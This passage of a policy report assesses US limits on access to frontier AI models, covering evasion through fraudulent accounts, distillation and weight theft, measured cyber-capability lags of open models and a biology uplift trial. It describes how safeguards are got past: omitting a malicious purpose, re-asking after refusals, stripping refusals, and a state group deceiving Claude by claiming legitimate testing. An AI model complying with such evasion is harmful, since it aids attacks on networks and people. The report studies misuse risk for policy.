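The period was also too short for a count of attacks to be good evidence of the ban's effect. Suppose that, without a ban, criminals would have used Fable in an average of two serious attacks a month. The expected number in 18 days would be 1.2, with a 30% chance of none. Victims and investigators often discover such attacks months later, if at all, and may never learn which model the attackers used.

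The episode is much more informative about enforcement. The US government got two hosted models taken offline worldwide less than five hours after sending a letter. It could do this because one American company obeyed and, as far as anyone has shown, held the only copies. But neither the government nor the company could separate foreign users from American ones that quickly.

### Checking who is foreign

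More time would have helped, though perhaps less than expected. A provider usually knows a customer's email address, payment card and approximate location, none of which reveals citizenship. Even a passport isn't enough, because the legal category of foreign person excludes lawful permanent residents, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. Under the order, a Brazilian with a green card could have kept using Fable, but a Brazilian on a work visa could not. To apply the rule properly, Anthropic would have needed to know the citizenship and immigration status of everyone using a product it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

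Limits by nationality are also harder to enforce when a company builds Anthropic's model into its own software, because it passes on requests from staff or clients with whom Anthropic has no direct contact. After the directive, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to evaluate whether they needed internal controls to establish users' nationality. A lasting ban would therefore depend on thousands of firms checking their own staff and clients, and some would check more carefully than others.

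A developer could demand identity documents from every user, as Anthropic does for its vetted cyber programme. That would keep out casual foreign users. It would be less effective against criminal groups, which can pay someone with the right documents to open an account, and it would not stop American criminals. It would also require law-abiding Americans to hand over documents even for routine tasks, such as getting help with a spreadsheet.

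Cutting off one named organisation is much easier, and Anthropic had done so only weeks before. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for Mythos, many of them abroad, and Anthropic then added about 50 more, including SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* reports that Anthropic removed the company immediately when the White House asked. The White House did not have to threaten export controls. It is less clear whether officials picked the right target. SK Telecom employed seven people in China and earned about $1.9 million there in 2024, and it denies any link. Officials were concerned about its parent group, which has large Chinese interests.

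### Whether the law supports such a limit

Courts might not uphold a nationality limit on hosted use. The directive treated access to a model as an export, which contradicted BIS's position since 2009. Mayer Brown notes that Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought BIS lacked that power.

The Harvard essay's argument depends on what counts as a "release" of technology. A deemed export requires that a foreigner receive the technology itself, and BIS said in 2016 that briefly seeing an item does not necessarily count. Someone who asks Fable a question gets an answer but never sees the weights or the source code. The government could reply that a user who collects enough answers can copy the model through distillation. But the rules already exempt something similar, object code (the form of a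 program that a computer runs), even though a skilled person can laboriously work out the source code from it.

On 23 June, a legal technology company that had employees in Canada and had been using Fable sued to overturn the directive. The department withdrew the controls a week later.

Doubts about the order's legality did little to slow enforcement. Lutnick's letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, and Anthropic complied the same evening while saying publicly that the order was wrong. Kessler told Congress that, unlike ordinary licence decisions, letters of this kind don't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. He added that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal". A developer that depends on the government's goodwill may obey a legally doubtful order until a court strikes it down, which could take longer than a model stays at the frontier.

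### Use from countries where a model is not sold

Developers have limited access by country for years, so those limits have a longer record than limits by nationality. They did not stop the Changsha group or the Chinese state hackers described earlier from using Claude. Outsiders can get around a country limit in three broad ways, and the protections that remain are very different for each.

| Route | What the outsider gets | Safeguards that remain |
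|---|---|---|
| False, borrowed or resold account | The hosted model, until the provider notices | All of them |
| Distillation | An imitation of the model | Perhaps some refusals |
| Theft of the weights | The model itself | Trained refusals, until the thief removes them |

The best figures on false accounts concern AI companies trying to copy a model, rather than people planning attacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of a larger campaign, with 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. Google and OpenAI had also said in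 February that Chinese companies were harvesting their models' outputs.

These accusations come from competitors, but if they are roughly right, country limits fail on a very large scale. The Alibaba figures work out at about 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 per account, which a busy programmer could easily send. A provider checking accounts one at a time would see nothing odd, so it has to notice that thousands of them are behaving alike.

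Anthropic did detect the campaigns, which is a point in favour of hosted access, but only after millions of exchanges, and the count excludes any campaigns it missed. The figures also don't show how likely a provider is to catch someone planning an attack. An attacker needs only one account and perhaps a few hundred exchanges, so the volume would not stand out. The content of the requests is more likely to reveal the attacker, because asking for a working exploit can trigger a classifier, while asking for help with ordinary code, as someone copying the model may do, does not.

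People who use false accounts are also still subject to the provider's safeguards, so this is the least worrying of the three routes for misuse. The Changsha group, for example, evaded Anthropic's country limit but not its monitoring.

Short lists of approved users seem to keep unauthorized people out better than a public service that excludes some countries. Russian-speaking criminals wanted an unreleased Claude model and never got access to it, although outsiders did get into Mythos through a vendor.

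### What distillation copies

To distill a stronger model (the teacher), a developer trains its own model (the student) on the teacher's answers. The student never receives the teacher's parameters, but it learns to imitate the teacher on the kinds of questions the developer asked, and some of that skill carries over to other questions. Distillation is a common and legitimate way for developers to make small, cheap versions of their own models, but Fortune (2026) reports a dispute about where standard practice ends and theft begins.

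A student model trained on another model's answers doesn't acquire most of that model's safeguards. Classifiers, monitoring and account bans run on the provider's computers, outside the model, so the student can't learn them from the answers. Refusals are a partial exception. If the student's developer asks dangerous questions and trains on the refusals, the student will learn to refuse some of them. But the developer chooses the training examples and can leave the refusals out.

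The teacher model's safeguards limit what a student model can learn directly. If Fable's classifiers block a question about exploits, the copier gets an answer from a weaker model instead. This protection works better for biology than for hacking. Detailed advice on handling a dangerous virus is fairly distinct from other knowledge, so a provider can try to keep it out of every answer. Hacking skill builds on programming skill, which providers sell to everyone, so a student that learns to write and debug code very well has also learned much of what an attacker needs.

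It is unknown how much the Chinese developers gained from distillation. The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much a model improved, and these companies also train on their own data and employ strong researchers. Kimi K2.7's good result in Anthropic's comparison may not be due to distillation, even though its developer, Moonshot, is one of the accused companies. Haiku 4.5 reproduced the same exploit, so the task may have been easy.

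A ban on foreign nationals would add little protection against this. The accused companies were already breaking Anthropic's rules on China, and the Alibaba campaign ended four days before Fable came out. People who can obtain 25,000 fraudulent accounts would look for American identities if foreign nationals were banned. That would probably cost them more, but this benefit comes from the identity check, which would work as well if it also admitted foreign nationals such as Canadians.

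### Stolen weights

Theft of the weights is the worst case, because the thief gets the complete model and can run it unmonitored. The developer has records of the questions asked during distillation, but none of how a thief uses a stolen model. The developer may not learn of the theft until someone publishes the model or uses it in an attack.

Few attackers could steal and use a frontier model, because they would have to break into a well-defended company or recruit someone inside, then find enough computing power to run a very large model. RAND drew up the five attacker tiers described earlier for a study of this problem, and the theft of a frontier model belongs near the top of that scale. Criminals would gain nothing from a state's theft if the state kept the weights secret, but a leak would make them available to everyone at once. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model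 only to approved researchers, and a copy was circulating publicly within about a week.

Limiting who may use a hosted model does not prevent theft of its weights. The only part of the June directive relevant to theft was the ban on Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom may handle the weights. That ban also had the strongest legal basis of any part of the directive, since the Harvard essay accepts that access to weights probably is a release of technology. But citizens can steal weights too, and many of the company's foreign-born staff needed the models for their work. Officials did not publicly allege in June that anyone had taken the weights, and their second letter restored those employees' access before any foreign customer's. A developer can protect weights better by limiting how many people of any nationality can copy them.

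### Earlier controls on software

Governments have tried to restrict software before. Sherman (2026) writes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that controls on intangible goods such as software and data have fared far worse than controls on physical goods. AInauten's *Encryption, spyware, and now Mythos*, a summary of a TechCrunch article, places the June directive in that history.

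The best-known case is encryption. Until the 1990s US law treated strong encryption as a munition. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting messages, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. The federal government investigated him for about three years but brought no charges. His supporters printed the program's source code as a book, which they could lawfully export, and volunteers overseas scanned it back into a computer. The government had dropped most of the controls by 2000.

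The controls also did lasting damage. To sell abroad, American companies had built deliberately weak "export-grade" encryption into their products. Fifteen years after the policy ended, in 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted it. An attacker could force a secure connection to use the weak version and then break the encryption, which exposed Americans as well as everyone else.

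Export controls on intrusion software ran into a different difficulty. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 states that coordinate their export controls, added the tools used to build and run spyware to its list. BIS published a draft American version in 2015 but withdrew it after security researchers objected that they would need licences to share details of software flaws with colleagues abroad. The Wassenaar members added exemptions for reporting flaws and responding to attacks in 2017, and the final American rule came out only in 2021. The spyware trade continued throughout, often with government permission. Israel, for instance, licensed foreign sales of the phone spyware Pegasus.

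The history of encryption controls is a close precedent for open-weight models, which also can't be recalled once released, but a poor one for hosted models. The US government could never have made every copy of PGP stop working, but it made Fable stop working in an evening. Substitutes are also harder to produce, because a few good programmers in any country could write an encryption program, while a frontier model takes computing power that few companies have. So, unlike controls on encryption, controls on hosted models have a real effect until someone publishes a comparable model.

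Limits on AI access face almost the same definition problem as controls on intrusion software. Amazon's researchers got past Fable's safeguards with a request that defenders make every day, and no one has found wording that covers attackers' use without also covering defenders' use. Lutnick avoided the problem by naming two products of one company in his letter, which therefore didn't cover GPT-5.5 or Kimi. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish technical thresholds for all developers. That would be fairer to Anthropic, but it still wouldn't restrict the use of a Chinese model that people have already downloaded.

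Controls on information have a clearer target in biology. Lawfare describes US arms regulations that already require a licence to give a foreigner technical data on biological agents designed or modified for military purposes. According to the Harvard essay, the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that a single answer from a model might count as controlled technology if someone needs it to develop a controlled item. Such a rule would restrict particular answers and leave the rest of the model available abroad. Since a provider can't tell which users are foreign, it would probably comply by refusing those answers to everyone, which would also stop an American who wanted to make a weapon.

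## Cyber misuse: how soon open models supply what is withheld

An attacker who loses access to a hosted American model can usually download a Chinese open model instead. How much the attacker loses by switching depends on how far the open model lags in capability and whether its safeguards hinder misuse. Government institutes and independent labs published several measurements of both in 2026. There is much less evidence about which models attackers use.

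### A lag of four to seven months

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of the lag in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and V4-Pro from DeepSeek, and looked for older closed models that had done equally well.

One part of the study used 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill such as attacking a website or working out what a compiled program does. AISI graded the tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them. The easiest 18 were for people with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest 8 were for specialists with more than ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months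 earlier, at every level of difficulty. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The other part used cyber ranges, simulated networks on which a model has to carry out a whole attack. The main range was The Last Ones, described earlier, which requires a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 stalled around step 11, about as far as Opus 4.5 got, though Opus 4.5 was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading model for hacking even when it was new.

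Together these results give a lag of 4 to 7 months. AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had put the lag at 6 to 10 months. AISI trusts the short tasks more than the ranges, partly because it has more of them. When a model stalls on a range, it is also hard to tell whether it lacks the skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan.

The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' list prices, a full run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 both always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. The same comparison between V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 gave $0.28 and $12.50.

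Low prices matter because they let an attacker run a model many times. A model that succeeds in one run out of ten has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten independent runs. CyberScoop's *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* quotes Albert Ziegler of the security company XBOW, who says that cheap models given more time now overtake frontier ones on some tasks, whereas six months earlier they would have got lost however long they ran. Repetition helps most when attackers are looking for flaws in their own copy of the software, because each failed run on a victim's network is another chance for someone to notice the attack.

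### Exploits lagged further behind

Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI, appeared on 16 July, too late for AISI's study. AISI tested it jointly with its American counterpart, CAISI, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it better than GLM-5.2 but well short of the frontier. On The Last Ones it reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack once, while the two most reliable closed models had finished it in six and seven of ten runs.

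The gap was wider on ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark that covers 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The model gets a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixed the flaw. It earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to full control, which means making the program run any code the attacker likes. Kimi K3, which never gained full control, as described earlier, scored 32%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

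The security lab Irregular found a similar pattern when it ran Kimi K3 on its own servers. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve a challenge in a set of multi-stage attack scenarios. No publicly evaluated model had solved any of these challenges by the end of 2025, and closed models began to do so only in early 2026. But Kimi K3 solved nothing in a harder set that requires finding new flaws in real software.

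The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was weaker at hacking than at other tasks. A US official had accused its developer, Moonshot, of training it on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. If those outputs covered mostly general knowledge and programming, they would have included few examples of attacks. The accusation comes from a rival government, and the explanation is a guess. If the explanation is correct, the weakness should disappear once a developer trains on hacking or on harder technical problems generally.

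Something similar happened within weeks at Z.ai, which announced GLM-5.3 in August. KrASIA reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2, although both have the same base model. Z.ai said it hadn't trained GLM-5.3 specifically for security and that the new ability emerged from broader training. It also conceded that the model was better at finding and confirming flaws than at exploiting them deeply.

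The new score came close to the 57.2% that CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports for Mythos Preview, the version of Mythos that Anthropic announced in April. The two scores are only roughly comparable, because Z.ai tested its own model and CAISI used its own version of the benchmark. Still, a lead in exploit writing that looked large in July had shrunk considerably by August.

By November, the research group Epoch AI had given GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but that had not yet reached users. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Jaeho Lee, 2026) reports that the model worked backwards from the fixes to build exploits for six versions of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. One exploit let a malicious website copy files from a visitor's computer.

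### The December result

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that it had matched Anthropic's closed model of June on three new ranges. It was the first open-weight model to reach that level. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, describes the ranges:

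- **Doing Life** is a small company network with sensible basic protection, including antivirus software on every machine. The model starts inside and has to complete 23 steps. Kimi K3.1 Pro finished in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10.
- **Doing Life Advanced** starts the model outside the network, with no passwords and one vulnerable website to attack. Kimi K3.1 Pro finished once in ten attempts. Mythos 5 never finished, though its average performance was similar.
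- **Zero Energy** has no deliberate weakness, and a security review had found no way in. Neither model succeeded in 12 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models succeeded in every run they completed.

A successful run with Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42. That is very little for control of a company's network, even if most real networks would be harder to take over.

Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models. A model that succeeds three times in ten could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%, so the result is better read as a failure to find any difference. AISI also didn't test exploit writing this time. Still, on networks like these, a model that anyone can download now does what only the best closed models could do in June. By this measure, one company caught up in less than five months, sooner than the 6 to 12 months Anthropic had forecast for many companies.

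### Why the estimates differ

In October Epoch AI put the lag at 6 to 7 months, which looks longer than AISI's figures. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses an index that combines many hacking benchmarks into one score. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives GLM-5.3 a score of 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), and below Mythos Preview (165). The best closed models had reached 171 by then.

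Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of dates. Epoch counted back from October, when it published the estimate. AISI counts from the release of the closed model to the release of the open one. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August, so AISI's method would give four or five months for the same scores. AISI's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro is about four and a half months, but attackers couldn't download the model until November, and counting to that date adds a few weeks.

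AISI's method gives the shortest wait because it counts from a closed model that the new open one has just matched. Other abilities take longer to reach open models. If GLM-5.3 fell slightly short of Mythos Preview, as Epoch's index suggests, attackers who wanted an open model as good as Mythos Preview had to wait from April until at least October. Defenders who plan around a four-month lag will sometimes, but not always, have more time than they expected.

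The measured lag also depends on the test. Epoch AI's index of general ability, which covers far more than hacking, shows an average lag of only four months since January 2026. Tests on which most models score near the maximum can also hide a gap. Epoch AI explains that many of the benchmarks first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview had this problem, so the two looked similar even though Mythos was much better at writing exploits. Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 at finding known vulnerabilities, with 84.5% on the CyberGym benchmark, deserves some caution for the same reason. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 still trailed Fable 5 on ExploitBench.

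The danger from open models can also grow while their lag behind closed models stays the same. AISI thinks the lag has broadly held since July, but some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has ever measured came in spring 2026. Open models are now making those jumps too, after the usual lag. AISI expects them to catch up during 2027 with the best closed models of December 2026.

### Where the tests mislead

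Simulated networks make every model look more dangerous than it is. In The Last Ones, one such network, the designers built in a route to the goal, the model starts inside the network, and nobody is watching for intruders. A real intruder who sets off an alarm may lose all their progress, while a model on the range can make mistakes for hours without consequence. The newer Doing Life ranges add antivirus software but still have no defenders who respond. UK AISI and CAISI therefore concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once someone had given it access. Many small businesses, schools and clinics run such systems.

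Other features of the tests make open models look weaker than they are. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the models through better prompts, tools or extra training (elicitation), and it thinks it underestimated the open models slightly as a result. The error could be larger for a skilled group that spends months adapting one model. Z.ai more than doubled GLM's score on ExploitBench without changing the base model, although few attackers have Z.ai's staff or computing power. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that testing models in isolation understates the risk, because attackers combine a model with tools and software that directs it. Booz Allen sells cyber services and has reason to stress the threat, but its point about tools is sound.

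Testing without defenders makes open and closed models alike look more capable than they are, so it distorts the estimate of absolute danger more than the estimate of the lag. Testing that makes little effort to draw out a model's abilities understates open models more, because an attacker can retrain them freely. These errors therefore don't simply cancel, and for a well-funded group the real lag is probably a little shorter than the published one.

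### How little the safeguards stop

CAISI tested whether GLM-5.2 would refuse 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, such as sabotage. It refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. CAISI also gave it ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve building an exploit step by step but state no malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 refused none of these, so an attacker only has to leave out the reason for the request.

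This may be why hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily GLM-5.2 could help them, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), although CAISI had found it fairly resistant to jailbreaks. Other open models were even less resistant. V4-Pro refused a few of AISI's tasks, mostly in reverse engineering, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again. Kimi K3's safeguards blocked nothing in the joint test.

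Kimi K3.1 Pro also refused nothing, which is more surprising because AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot said it had reduced the model's offensive abilities before release. The model still matched Mythos 5 on a simulated network. Perhaps the reduction affected exploit writing, or perhaps the model would have done even better without it.

Better refusals in open models wouldn't help for long, because users can remove them. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, calls doing so "trivial" in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). It is therefore fair to assume, as in the worked model, that an open model has no working safeguards against cyber misuse.

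The published lags don't reflect this difference between open and closed models. To measure the American models' full ability, the institutes switched off their classifiers and other outer safeguards, but they tested Kimi and GLM as released. They therefore compared open models that attackers can get with versions of closed models that the public can't. Someone who wants an exploit and keeps getting blocked by Fable's classifiers may already be better off with GLM-5.3, whatever the lag.

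### What the gap implies for a ban

Replacing the worked model's invented rates with those measured in the cyber tests gives a rough check of its condition for a ban. The table assumes that everyone who loses the closed model switches to the open one, nobody evades the ban, and people stopped by safeguards give up.

| Test | Open model | Closed model | When a ban reduces successes |
|---|---|---|---|
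| The Last Ones, July | Kimi K3: 1 of 10 | Two best models: 6 and 7 of 10 | If safeguards stop less than about 85% of attempts |
| Full control of V8, July | Kimi K3: 0 of 41 | Leading models: 20 of 41 on average | Unless safeguards stop every attempt |
| Doing Life, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 3 of 10 | Mythos 5: 2 of 10 | Never |
| Zero Energy, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 0 of 12 | GPT-6 Astra models: every completed run | Unless safeguards stop every attempt |

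A ban can clearly help against the hardest attacks, which open models can't yet carry out. It stops helping once they catch up, and it becomes harmful if the withheld model had decent safeguards. A ban on Mythos 5 would have stopped helping against attacks on ordinary company networks by November, about five months after the model came out. A government could keep extending the ban to newer models, but each extension would protect mainly against the newest kind of attack.

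These rates come from simulations, so they are a better guide to how the models rank than to real break-ins. The assumption that everyone switches also favors the case against restriction, and the evidence on actual attackers only partly supports it.

### What attackers use

In the best-known case, a Chinese state-sponsored group used a closed model, Claude, against about thirty targets in 2025. Booz Allen calls it the first large espionage campaign conducted almost entirely by AI. According to Anthropic, the group told Claude that it was doing legitimate security testing. CAISI later got GLM-5.2 to write exploits in a similar way, by not mentioning any malicious purpose. The group could surely have run an open model, but it took the trouble to get around Anthropic's limits on China at a time when open models were, by AISI's figures, 6 to 10 months behind closed ones.

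The lone hacker who broke into at least 14 companies also chose closed models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. ThreatCluster's *AI-Driven Cyber Threats Escalate* cites an evaluation in which an open Chinese model, Kimi 2.5, competed with both on structured security tasks. The hacker had a comparable open model available but didn't need it, because the closed models did what was asked.

Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, says in Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) that hackers are still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT than open models, because open models take expertise and a great deal of computing power. The open model Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than any home computer has.

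But that obstacle is shrinking. An attacker can rent an open model from a hosting company that may not look closely at what customers do with it. Underground markets also sell jailbroken frontier models and ready-made hacking services, according to Meredith Burkart of the security company Halcyon. Buyers don't need to know how to run a model and may not even know which one they are using.

In August, analysts from Google and Accenture said groups were turning to open-weight models to get around the guardrails on closed ones. Cybersecurity Dive quotes John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, who asked why an attacker would work in a place "where you could potentially be observed". These analysts see many intrusions, so their view is worth taking seriously, but the article gives no figures and no example of a group that switched.

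For many recent attacks, nobody has publicly identified the model. Axios describes two such attacks without naming the model used in either. In the JadePuffer ransomware case, one hacker used AI agents to write exploit code, steal data and negotiate with the victim. One agent rewrote a failed exploit in 31 seconds, but it also seems to have made up the bitcoin address for the ransom, and it left the victim's data unrecoverable. In the other case, a lone attacker did weeks of work in 72 hours.

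Reports of "open-source AI agents" can also mislead, because an agent is the software that directs a model, and an open-source agent can use a closed model as easily as an open one. Axios used the phrase for the July attack on Taiwan's government, but the model used in that attack remains unidentified.

Some attackers do switch from hosted models to open ones, and probably more do so than a year ago. They reportedly switch because of refusals and the fear of being watched, which apply whether or not a government bans foreign users. There is no public case of an attacker losing access to a hosted model because of nationality and then moving to an open one. A ban would therefore change little for careful groups, which already have a motive to leave. It would matter more for the careless majority, who stay with Claude or ChatGPT out of convenience and are the easiest for providers to catch.

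### What the known cases hide

The public record almost certainly overstates the share of attackers who use closed models, because only hosted models leave logs for a provider to search. In an invented example, 100 attackers use closed models and 100 use open ones. If providers catch 40 of the first group and investigators identify the model used by 5 of the second, closed models account for 89% of the known cases but only half of all cases. A difference in detection of that size is plausible.

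The record also over-represents clumsy attackers, such as the hacker in the 14-company case. Researchers told Axios that early AI-assisted attacks often involve exposed servers, or prompts left behind in the malicious software. Attacks by more careful groups may never appear in the record, or may appear as ordinary break-ins with no sign of AI.

The companies that publish these cases also have something to gain from them. An AI company that reports a disrupted attack shows that its monitoring works, and security companies sell protection from the attacks they describe. These incentives don't make the reports false, but nobody has a similar incentive to report attacks in which AI made no difference.

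Counting harm directly avoids some of these problems. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early October that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos Preview and that little had changed in the month since Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. He also said the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos itself had leaked in April. A rush of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software followed, which people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stands by his view but says he is nervous about it.

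The quiet month and the noisy one are both weak evidence. Epoch's index puts GLM-5.3 slightly below Mythos Preview, so the test Lambert describes may only have begun with Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. A disclosed flaw is also not an attack, and many of the people using AI to find flaws are defenders. The Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies, from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a warning in June despite the limited data. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads it as a sign that they no longer think anyone can keep these abilities from malicious users.

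A simpler reason may explain why better open models haven't yet led to a visible disaster. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, saw no increase by September in attacks that use previously unknown flaws, and guesses that most criminals don't need them because they still make enough money from old flaws that victims never patched. An attacker in that position loses very little when a government withholds a model that finds new flaws.

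## Biological misuse: what the evidence shows and why it differs

Open-weight models already answer expert questions about dangerous pathogens, and most refuse only a minority of risky requests. But someone who wants to start an epidemic also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. In the largest public trial, AI models gave novices little measurable help with laboratory work. If models can offer only that much help, banning a well-protected one would do little to reduce biological risk. A ban could matter much more if a new model helped people complete the laboratory work and no open model could do the same.

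### How biology differs from hacking

Biological attempts are rare, averaging about one every two and a half years in the past cases that Righetti cites. A ban that delayed AI help by six months would therefore have about an 80% chance of covering no attempt, but it might still be worthwhile. In Righetti's scenario, AI help accounts for about 12,000 of the 14,000 expected deaths a year, so a six-month delay would save about 6,000 lives on average if nobody could get similar help elsewhere in the meantime. More than 99 times out of 100, however, the delay would prevent nothing.

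A single weakly protected model is also more dangerous when attackers are rare. Most hackers use whatever is convenient, so good safeguards on the popular models stop a lot of ordinary cybercrime. When the harm depends on one or two determined people, which models are popular matters less than whether any capable model will help them.

Bengio and colleagues report that novices with the right information would still have to acquire equipment, obtain regulated materials and carry out complex procedures to produce a pathogen. These obstacles limit how much any model can help, and they also narrow the difference between models. A novice whose cell cultures keep dying loses little by using the second-best model instead of the best. Delaying access to a new model is therefore most valuable when that model can remove an obstacle that older ones can't.

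Biological countermeasures take far longer to develop than a software patch. Even Covid-19 vaccines, which scientists developed unusually fast, took most of 2020. Bengio and colleagues list defences such as cleaner indoor air, broad-spectrum antiviral drugs and better disease surveillance, most of which would take years. A delay of four to seven months, the lag AISI measured in July for hacking, is too short to finish them, but it might be long enough to persuade more DNA manufacturers to check their orders. Defenders also can't know which pathogen an attacker will choose.

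Finally, an outbreak that starts abroad can spread to the country that restricted access. If a ban pushes a foreign attacker from an American model to an unmonitored one, Americans may still catch the disease. Some computer worms also spread worldwide, so this difference between biological and cyber misuse is one of degree. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls the risks of open-weight models an area of mutual interest, partly because the models spread across borders.

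### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off, and 76 to use the internet without AI.

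The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. Nobody taught them the techniques. The main measure was how many participants completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Measure | With AI | Internet only |
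|---|---|---|
| Core tasks, researchers' assumption beforehand | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Core tasks, forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Core tasks, result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Growing cells, result | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Growing cells, among those who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The difference on the core tasks was not statistically significant, but only nine people completed them, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6.

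Other measures suggest a modest benefit. People with AI got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In an analysis planned after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled results across tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Among participants who attended regularly, the AI group's advantage in growing cells was statistically significant.

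The models often recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA. Participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Watching someone handle cells may teach more than reading instructions. But the participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access never uploaded a photograph of their work, so more practised users might have gained more.

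The trial was easier than a real attempt in one respect, because participants didn't have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. It also tested models that are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

### Larger gains on paper and on screen

OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology protocols in a written test that Bengio and colleagues cite. Yet novices who could ask o3 for help were no more likely to complete the core tasks than those who could not. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts write such tests in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer.

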